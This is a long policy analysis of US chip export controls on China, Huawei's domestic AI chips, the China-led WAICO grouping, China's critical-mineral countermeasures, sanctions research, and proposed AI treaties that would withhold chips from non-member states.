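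Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. If a Blackwell chip costs $35,000, six months of that spending would buy about 700,000 of them. On those figures, Huawei replaced roughly a quarter of what China would have bought, and the five Chinese suppliers together probably replaced not much more than two fifths. This estimate is rough because Huang had reason to give a high figure for lost sales, and a Chinese market with free access might by now be larger than he said.

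Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", systems that join many 910C chips to work as one machine. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that one such system, with 384 chips, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent but used about four times as much electricity. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than it can make better chips. Huawei also says its next chip, due in early 2027, is nine months ahead of schedule and will double performance.

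Production is the tighter limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. It prints fine circuits by exposing the same wafer several times on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, made mostly by South Korean companies. The United States barred the sale of this memory to China in December 2024, and CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, started making it years after the South Koreans. TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's 910C in 2025 and found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Some of Huawei's early growth therefore came from foreign parts bought before the rules tightened or obtained despite them.

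Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu admits the company can't meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He also claims Huawei's chips already outsell Nvidia's there, but IDC's figures for the first half of the year don't support this.

Chinese chips are further along at running finished models than at training new ones. IDC says government agencies, internet companies and telecoms firms are adopting them. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently released software tools to help other developers use them. But Li thinks Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. The shipment figures don't show what share of Chinese AI runs on Chinese chips, because companies still use the Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years.

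### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese developers trail the best American models by much less than their shortage of chips would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

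Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' progress despite the controls to more efficient algorithms, synthetic training data, better use of memory and smuggled chips. It concludes that developers will get around any single point of control, but acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. A developer that matches last spring's best American model may still be unable to serve it to as many customers or run as many experiments.

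How much a seven-month lag matters also depends on how Beijing expects AI to be used. If it mainly wants AI for its factories and offices, it loses little by being behind. If it fears that the leader will use AI to build still better AI, or to break into its networks, the lag could be a serious military disadvantage, and an offer of equal access would be worth far more.

### Why China's chip programme doesn't settle the argument

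China began building its own chip supply before the 2022 American export controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019, with 204 billion. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. A third fund followed in 2024, with 344 billion yuan. If it had exceeded the second fund by the same proportion as the second exceeded the first, it would have had about 300 billion, so the extra money since 2022 looks modest. But American pressure also began before 2022. Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and put Huawei on a restricted list in 2019, which may have enlarged the second fund.

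China has also pursued self-reliance in products that other countries were willing to sell it. It began developing its own airliner, the C919, in 2008, while Boeing and Airbus were competing to sell it planes.

The critics' strongest evidence is that when Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing steered companies towards domestic chips and restricted imports. Many H200s got no further than Hong Kong. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia told shareholders its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of customers and developers, as Huang had warned.

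Xu's explanation is that Chinese chips are weaker but their supply is guaranteed. This supports the critics, but it also suggests that an American promise to keep selling chips would matter more to Beijing if it could trust it. In the formula from the previous section, China's doubts about American promises raise k, the chance that the penalty continues after the target complies. A government that rejects chips because it expects another ban might accept them under an agreement that made a ban hard to impose.

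Supporters of denial can answer that pursuing independence puts China at a serious disadvantage. Its companies use more power, train with fewer chips and rent computing abroad, and the H200s in Hong Kong suggest that many would still prefer to buy from Nvidia. This gives the United States leverage, but no American government has tried to trade it for limits on dangerous AI. The 2022 rules listed no action China could take to have them lifted. Controls without such a condition encourage the target to develop substitutes and give it no reason to join an agreement.

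### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The critics also predict a rival bloc, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could become one. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include 12 Asian and 10 African countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). No G7 or EU country signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

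At the end of July, eight more countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026)). The total later reached 38. China was the first to ratify (曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026)), and on 9 November its foreign ministry said the organisation was still being set up. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

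WAICO asks little of its members. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Клерк.ру mentions sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research. Neither account mentions a limit on training AI models or a penalty for outsiders. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. The size of the membership is therefore weak evidence of how many countries would accept real obligations from Beijing.

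Chip denial doesn't explain most of the membership. News reports name 19 of the 38 members, and only seven of those (China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Venezuela) were in the bottom tier of the 2025 Diffusion Rule, which would have denied them nearly all advanced chips. The other 12 could have bought at least some.

China presents WAICO as open to everyone. Its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. In the same month, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited more countries along the Mekong and urged them to reject exclusive "small circles" (Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for new 'golden decade' of Lancang-Mekong cooperation* (2026)). Some members hope for computing power and models as well as courses. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for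 all countries to have affordable access to both and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports. But Huawei gives Chinese customers priority and sells to only a few abroad, so WAICO can't replace the chips Washington withholds until Huawei has some to spare.

### Countries courted by both sides

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed Pax Silica, the American declaration on secure supply chains, in June 2026, and its government signed the agreement for WAICO, the Chinese initiative, in July. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* says Kazakhstan is the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to have joined WAICO, and that it needs both American and Chinese technology and wants a say in the rules.

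In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI that Pax Silica was incompatible with rival initiatives. Mint's *U.S. Asks Countries To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes the draft as saying "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters couldn't establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change. RTVI's *«Нельзя усидеть на двух стульях»* reports that Beijing was discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. Such limits would make American models harder to replace and WAICO less attractive.

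Countries that can't make advanced chips have so far bargained with the suppliers instead of trying to build their own.

| Country | Own advanced AI chips | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | no | accepted American security terms and turned away from Huawei |
| Malaysia | no | accepted the November rule for American companies but not for other investors |
| Kazakhstan | no | signed both declarations |
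| Indonesia | no | signed with WAICO and stayed out of Pax Silica |
| China | yes, but weaker | subsidises its chipmakers and restricts imports |

Indonesia and Brazil had already joined WAICO when the November rule added them to the countries that need licences for advanced chips, so the rule can't explain why they joined, though it could affect what they do next. Indonesia still appears to have separate arrangements with American entities, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

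The table fits the formula, since denial has the most effect where s is low. This is only partly encouraging for an AI agreement, because the countries easiest to influence host data centres but train few leading models. The one country that trains many is the hardest to influence.

### American satellites after 1999

An earlier American export ban shows substitution over a longer period. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After some of them helped China investigate failed launches, Congress feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles, so from March 1999 it treated commercial satellites as munitions. Any satellite containing a listed American part needed a State Department licence, and a Chinese launch became practically impossible.

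The French-based company now called Thales Alenia Space responded with satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts. The first went up on a Chinese rocket in 2005. China developed a large communications satellite and sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela, which were launched in 2007 and 2008. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent by 2008. The collapse of telecoms investment in 2001 and stronger European competition also contributed, and the industry sells so few large satellites a year that market shares fluctuate. Still, the losses worried Congress enough that it allowed the government to remove most commercial satellites from the munitions list. The government did so in 2014, though the ban on exports to China remained.

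Replacing American parts was harder than Thales Alenia's advertising implied. In 2013 the State Department fined the American supplier Aeroflex $8 million for unlicensed exports, including parts that had ended up in satellites Thales Alenia sold as free of American components. Thales Alenia stopped offering those satellites.

Unlike the chip controls, the satellite case included a stated exchange. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in return the United States said it would resume processing licences for launches in China. The bargain broke down within a year, when the United States accused a Chinese company of supplying missile parts to Pakistan. China denied it, but in 2002 published its first list of controlled missile exports. It did so without joining the international group that coordinates missile controls.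 It later applied to join, but the members didn't admit it. Access to a valuable market could therefore win a commitment from China, but the two sides had not agreed in advance on how to settle an accusation of cheating.

### What research on exclusion and sanctions finds

Castle's *The politics of non-membership* finds support for the idea that excluding a country from a trade agreement weakens its political cooperation with the members. Excluded countries lose trade and influence over new rules, and may see the agreement as a threat. The study covers nearly all preferential trade agreements and uses countries' voting records in the United Nations General Assembly. Castle's example is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which left out China. Governments risk little in General Assembly votes, though, and members may leave out countries they already distrust. Trade agreements also rarely offer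 every outsider a simple way to join, whereas an AI agreement could.

Research on sanctions is closer to the case of a government under pressure to change its policy. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the standard survey, covers 174 cases from the First World War onward in its third edition. It grades each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and, separately, on how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two grades and counts a score of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, 34 percent of sanctions succeeded. About half succeeded when the demand was modest, and about 30 percent when the aim was to weaken the target's military or win some other major change of policy.

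In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He attributed 18 to the use of force, found that the target had never conceded in 8, classed 6 as trade disputes rather than political ones, and judged the evidence unclear in 3. He accepted only 5, or 4 percent of the 115. Some of his reclassifications are debatable, because sanctions and military pressure often work together. But an AI agreement that relied on chip denial alone, with no threat of force, would be closer to the cases he accepted than to those he rejected.

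Both counts leave out threats that worked without being carried out. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes. Forty targets give way at once, and 20 of the other 60 give way after sanctions begin. A survey of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 33 percent, although 60 percent of the targets gave way. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many American disputes ended at the threat stage, and with larger concessions than those in which sanctions followed. Such counts can also overstate success, since a threat that the target ignores and the sender quietly drops may go unrecorded.

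This point supports the case for a future AI agreement more than the case for the existing controls, because Washington imposed the 2022 rules without first making a demand that China could meet to avoid them. Drezner also argued, in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), that countries expecting future conflict concede less because each concession weakens them in the next dispute. By that reasoning, the same chip ban would win more concessions from Malaysia than from China, even if China had no chipmakers.

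### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The most direct test would be to offer China a guaranteed supply of advanced chips in return for specified limits that inspectors could check. Nobody has made this offer. If China negotiated over the terms, that would support the view that denying chips creates useful pressure. If it refused even with credible protection against another ban, that would suggest it valued its own industry more than anything the members could sell it.

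Some evidence could come even if no country is offered membership. If denying China chips pushes it to make its own, Chinese output should grow fastest in the products that Washington restricts. Chinese companies have also expanded quickly in older kinds of chips, which the United States has mostly left unrestricted, so a fair test would compare growth in restricted and unrestricted products after allowing for subsidies.

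Huawei's exports will show whether WAICO can become a bloc in practice. Huawei has published plans for a new chip each year from 2027 to 2029. If it starts supplying Indonesia or Kazakhstan in quantity, that country will have less to lose from an American refusal. Both will still need Washington's permission for their largest data centres if Chinese demand continues to absorb everything Huawei makes.

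## China's export controls on critical minerals

China has answered American restrictions with export controls on minerals that are hard to get elsewhere. The most important are gallium and germanium, used in chips, and the rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets. Since 2023 Beijing has required licences for a growing list of these materials, and in December 2024 it banned some sales to the United States. Both governments suspended their latest measures after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and the suspensions run out in January 2027. Any group of states that penalised China for staying outside an AI agreement would have to expect the same response.

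### The exchange, move by move

Most of the Chinese measures came within days of one by the United States or its allies. Global Trade Alert, which records governments' trade measures, lists the dates of the early ones.

| American or allied measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: Dutch licences for chipmaking machines, following the American chip controls of 2022 | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium |
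| 17 October 2023: tighter American chip controls | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite |
| no major chip rule in the preceding weeks | 15 August 2024: licences for antimony |
| 2 December 2024: new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: Trump's worldwide tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths |
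| 30 September 2025: blacklist extended to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: five more rare earths, and rules on foreign-made goods |
| 8 June 2026: longer list of "Chinese military companies" | 22 June 2026: export controls on ten American companies |

China's first three measures required export licences for every destination, so Beijing could refuse some buyers without announcing a ban. The December 2024 measure openly targeted the United States. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the measure also covered superhard materials and ordered stricter checks on graphite. At the same time, China banned sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users.

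In April 2025, after new US tariffs rather than a chip rule, China put export controls on seven of the heavier rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures. The two governments then raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent before cutting them in May. The United States complained that China was approving magnet exports too slowly, and stopped sales to China of chip-design software and some jet-engine parts. In June, in London, the two sides agreed to ease both sets of restrictions. A month later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again was part of the magnet deal, so Jensen Huang's lobbying was not the only reason.

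The next round began with the Affiliates Rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains that the rule extended the Commerce Department's blacklist to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. Nine days after the rule was published, China added five rare earths, processing equipment and battery materials to its own export controls.

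China also claimed authority over goods made abroad. From 1 December 2025, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for certain products if selected Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 percent of the products' value, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). A component worth $2,000 would exceed that threshold if it contained just over $2 of these materials.

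The United States had used similar rules against China for years, claiming control of foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* describes a matching Chinese clause for goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes an ownership test like the American one. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) notes that the rules also covered components for semiconductors and AI. Beijing would have judged applications for the most advanced chips case by case, so it could have slowed production of the chips that Washington was withholding from China.

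### The Busan truce and what remains in force

Trump responded to the October rules by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff. He dropped the threat at Busan on 30 October 2025. China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for the same period. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange. China also suspended its December 2024 ban until 27 November 2026.

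In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027 without repealing any controls, and in November each published its part. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the American part as *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On 9 November China extended the pause on its October 2025 rules and on its ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027, the American broadcaster VOA reports.

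Exporters still need licences for all these materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the suspension never covered the April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths. The ban on sales to American military users also continues. China can therefore slow deliveries without formally breaking the truce. American officials say that China has not kept its promises on minerals, and The National reports that Bessent urged Beijing in early November to carry them out "fully and immediately". Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* reports that the presidents made no progress on the problem at their September summit.

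China has not yet used minerals to retaliate against the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. Its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later the ministry extended the gallium suspension, although it could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says that Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch". Beijing may also have welcomed Trump's successful campaign to get Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, though there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

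Relations worsened within days. On 25 November Washington announced a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. On 30 November it warned American companies that they could lose their assets in China under new Chinese decrees if they complied with certain foreign export controls, as Martin reports in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. The same day China announced export controls on humanoid robots and their parts. Newstream's *Čína vytáhla v obchodní válce s USA novou zbraň* puts sales of these robots and related machine parts to the United States at only $379 million in the first ten months of 2026, but Tesla relies on Chinese parts for its Optimus robot. On 2 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. Trump and Xi can discuss the dispute in Miami in mid-December, before the first suspensions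 expire.

### Why China has so much leverage

In 2024, China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the strongest type of permanent magnet, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2005 it made about half of those magnets. Rare earth ores exist in many countries, but few companies outside China can separate the metals, which are chemically very similar, or turn them into magnets. China also produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

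The materials are cheap compared with the goods that need them. The IEA estimates that tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. That is $40 on a $40,000 car, which implies that its rare earths cost about $20. A factory that can't get them may be unable to finish the car.

China gives up little revenue when it refuses to sell rare-earth magnets. The 58,000 tonnes it exported in 2024 would be worth $2.9 billion at $50 a kilogram, not much more than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter of 2026.

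The International Energy Agency estimates that fully enforcing China's October 2025 export controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. This is best read as an upper limit, because Beijing would probably approve some licences and companies would draw on stocks or redesign products.

### Prices, shipments and factory closures

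The April 2025 controls disrupted car production in the United States and Europe, even though the shortage was temporary. Exports of the seven elements and their magnets fell sharply that April and May, and some carmakers that ran short cut production or closed factories for a time. Ford shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for lack of magnets, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, which draws on a BBC report.

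Beijing then approved more licences and shipments recovered, but prices outside China did not return to normal. In 2025, some rare earths cost up to six times as much in Europe as in China. The IEA's 2026 outlook found that European prices were still about five times Chinese prices for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times for germanium.

China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, according to trade figures in *US-China-Handelsfrieden*, an article on a German investment site. About 4,000 tonnes, or 9.6 percent, went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. Slow licensing or American manufacturers buying magnets elsewhere could explain the low share.

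The American arms industry is at greater risk, because the truce doesn't cover it. *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons* (UA.News) describes a study that found antimony, gallium, germanium or tungsten in more than 28,000 components of American weapons systems. According to the researchers, Chinese restrictions were already lengthening delivery times.

### New mines, refineries and stockpiles

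Other countries have begun to replace Chinese supply. China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). It should fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. The American company MP Materials stopped selling its rare-earth concentrate to China in July 2025, and USA Rare Earth began large shipments from a Brazilian operation in October 2026, according to Kumaresan's *USAR, CRML, UAMY, MP Stocks Drop Premarket*.

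Magnets are the main bottleneck. Even with planned expansions, existing operations outside China would meet only about half of the non-Chinese demand for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, a quarter of the demand for refined metals and less than a fifth of the demand for magnets. New mines take about eight years to open, and some of the equipment has only one supplier outside China. Switching to other elements is also risky. After April 2025, many magnet makers tried holmium in place of the restricted elements, and in October China added holmium to its control list.

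Refineries outside China cost on average about 50 percent more to run. They can still make money while European prices are several times Chinese ones, but Beijing can lower European prices by relaxing its controls, which makes investors cautious. Shares in American mineral companies fell after China extended the gallium suspension, though investors were also watching for new American tariffs. Governments can reduce the risk to investors by guaranteeing producers a minimum price. The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years.

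Stockpiles are much cheaper. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could hold stocks of 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. A stockpile only delays a shortage, but the delay gives factories time to adjust and weakens the threat of a sudden cutoff.

Japan has only partly reduced its vulnerability to China's export controls. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan backed a successful WTO complaint against Chinese quotas and worked with its manufacturers to use less of these minerals. It now needs 30 percent less than it did then, but China was still able to put new pressure on Japan in January 2026 by tightening controls on dual-use exports to it.

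American arms makers will have to adjust faster, because from 1 January 2027 the Pentagon will widen its ban on buying certain Chinese magnets, tungsten and tantalum. An industry association says approving new suppliers may take up to two years, and has asked for exemptions.

### What the retaliation achieved

The timing of China's controls is unlikely to be a coincidence. If Washington took an important trade or chip measure every 60 days on average, and China timed its controls independently, each Chinese measure would have a 5 percent chance of coming within three days of an American one. Three of the six Chinese measures before Busan did so, which would happen by chance only about once in 450 times. The 60-day interval is an assumption, but the result would still be unlikely if Washington acted every month.

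China probably prepared many of its controls in advance and used American measures as the occasion to announce them. Its export-control law dates from 2020, and new regulations on dual-use goods took effect two days before the December 2024 ban. Officials could hardly have drafted the long lists of October 2025 in nine days. According to SMM, a metals information service, the Commerce Ministry described the October rules as ordinary practice for goods with military uses. The timing therefore does not show that China would have left these minerals uncontrolled if Washington had done nothing.

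The retaliation worked best against new American measures. Washington again allowed sales of chip-design software and the H20 chip, and agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule a month after publishing it. It also cut tariffs, though falling markets and complaints from American importers also pushed Trump to do so. But the main chip controls of 2022 to 2024 remain, and the threat of another mineral shortage did not prevent the November 2026 rule. That rule could do China serious harm. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese companies would get nearly a third of the country's advanced computing power from data centres rented abroad.

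The controls also gave other governments a reason to finance China's competitors. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, although they have spent much less than they promised.

### Penalising a country that can retaliate

In the earlier condition for joining, (q − k) × P × (1 − s) > J, retaliation mainly lowers q, the chance that members will impose the penalty. With the earlier figures and k at 5 percent, q must be above about 94 percent, so a target country will stay out if it sees more than about a 6 percent chance that members will back down.

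China has seen the United States back down more than once, so it would probably estimate q to be far lower. If its estimate were 70 percent, the members would need a penalty of more than 19.2, instead of 14, to recruit it. A harsher penalty would also invite harsher retaliation, which could lower q again. In the climate-club simulations, retaliation broke up small coalitions, but those simulations modelled tariffs, few of which can stop a car factory within weeks as export controls on critical minerals can.

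China can also target a single member, as it targeted the United States in 2024 and Japan in 2026. In the opening example, each of the five members gains 3, and the penalty and the retaliation cost them 11 in total, or 2.2 each if they share it equally. If all the retaliation falls on one member, it loses 6.2, more than twice its gain, and has a strong reason to object. The others would have to compensate it or share their mineral stocks with it.

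Few smaller states can retaliate in this way. Malaysia is a distant second to China in refining rare earths, and it accepted most of the American chip rule within days. A few poor countries do control a scarce material. The Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted cobalt exports in 2025, which was the main reason prices rose by around 130 percent. A country's ability to retaliate depends on how hard its exports are to replace, whatever the size of its economy.

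Members could wait to threaten China with a chip ban until they had enough stockpiles, refineries and magnet plants to withstand its retaliation. But AI developers will probably train several more generations of models before new magnet plants are finished.

The alternative is a bargain like the one at Busan, where China and the United States each suspended a control in exchange for the other doing the same, with the same expiry date. China could accept limits on AI training in return for chips, and the United States could accept the same limits in return for reliable mineral supplies. But the current truce lasts only until January, and neither government has offered to add AI limits to it.

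## Draft AI treaties that withhold chips and models from non-members

The US government has never told China what it would have to do to get unrestricted chips, but several researchers have proposed such terms. In each proposal, a country gets advanced AI chips if it accepts limits on dangerous AI, and the countries that make the chips refuse to sell to non-members. The proposals differ most in how much a member must give up.

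The strictest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members could keep running existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

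*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a milder "Secure Chips Agreement". Each country would regulate its own largest training runs, and a new International AI Agency would check that it did. Participating countries would not sell large quantities of the best chips to any country that failed the check. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes similar safety rules and adds a promise that the countries gaining most from AI will share the benefits with other members.

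| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | AI chips and chipmaking machines | large quantities of the best AI chips, and the machines that make them | chips, chipmaking inputs, large-scale cloud computing, high-risk models |
| From whom | every non-member | countries that fail the agency's check | non-members and expelled members |
| Who decides | a technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes | the agency checks, exporting countries refuse | members jointly |
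| Release condition | join and open chips to monitoring | sign up and pass the check | adopt and enforce common safety rules |
| Members receive | chips for running existing models | chips for running and training models | chips, plus aid such as subsidised models or cash |

### Chips, rented computing and force

Article VI of the MIRI draft presumes that members may buy AI chips from one another, as long as the treaty's technical body tracks them. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines, even to another member, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Sales of AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members would face a "presumption of denial". Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members other advanced chips, including the kind found in phones. If the technical body often refused, the penalty would hurt countries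 that had no interest in training AI.

The draft would still let a non-member rent chips in a member's data centre, because inspectors would monitor how customers used them. Scher and colleagues add that members could later ban such rentals and cut off access to models hosted on developers' servers. O'Keefe would consider extending export controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of models known to be very risky. Belfield focuses on the best AI chips, which make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

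Only the MIRI draft lets members use force. If members had credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let them sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. Except in emergencies, they would have to try measures such as sanctions first, and they would have to announce what would make them stop. Scher and colleagues count the right to own chips without facing such action as a reason to join. Pape re-examined sanctions cases and credited many apparent successes to force, so this clause might do more to recruit some countries than the chip ban.

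### Joining and leaving

A country that joined the MIRI agreement would have 120 days to find its large clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty without other members' consent. A country that distrusted either government might doubt that joining would secure its chips for long. Belfield's proposal would put inspections in a separate agency and let exporters reconsider once a country complied, much as the EU lifts a fishing card.

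A country leaving the MIRI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large clusters or disable them under supervision. Under ordinary export controls, a buyer keeps the chips it already has. To address this weakness, Belfield suggests that chips could require an electronic permit that the other side renews regularly, and slow down or stop working without it. Scher and colleagues think on-chip controls strong enough to resist a government would take another two to five years to develop. Remote shutdown would strengthen the penalty, but a government might hesitate to run its hospitals on computers that another government could turn off.

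Belfield would withhold chips only in the last of four stages. The first is a registry of the best chips, which could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then trace who was responsible for each chip, and manufacturers would add the hardware controls.

### The chemical weapons treaty

The closest precedents are treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons. Unlike the ozone treaty, both restrict materials that members go on using themselves.

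The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Its members may send nerve agents and similar chemicals only to one another, and only for purposes such as medical research. The ban on trade with non-members also covers less dangerous chemicals with some industrial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. That part of the ban began three years later, and until then members could sell these chemicals to non-members that certified how they would use them. Non-members can still buy bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene if they provide that certification.

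When the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 87 countries had ratified it, and 193 belong today. The best evidence that its ban on trading certain chemicals with non-members helped comes from the United States. American chemical companies warned that staying outside the treaty could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved it five days before it took effect. That sum was only about 1 percent of American chemical exports, and senators also weighed security arguments, so the ban was at most one reason for their vote. American chipmakers would feel similar pressure only if a strong AI agreement existed without the United States, which is unlikely because American companies design most AI chips.

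The ban has had little effect on governments with strong military reasons to stay out. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have still not joined, nor has South Sudan. Syria joined in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus.

Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it counted as an outsider even though its government promised to follow the rules. An AI agreement would need to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwanese sites through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

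### Nuclear suppliers and full inspections

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, forbids members to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can monitor the material involved. It does not require monitoring of the buyer's other nuclear sites. Belfield cites the article as the model for the Secure Chips Agreement, but a rule that covers the whole country is closer to the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1992, under which members sell only to countries that open all their nuclear sites to inspection. The main exporters had formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

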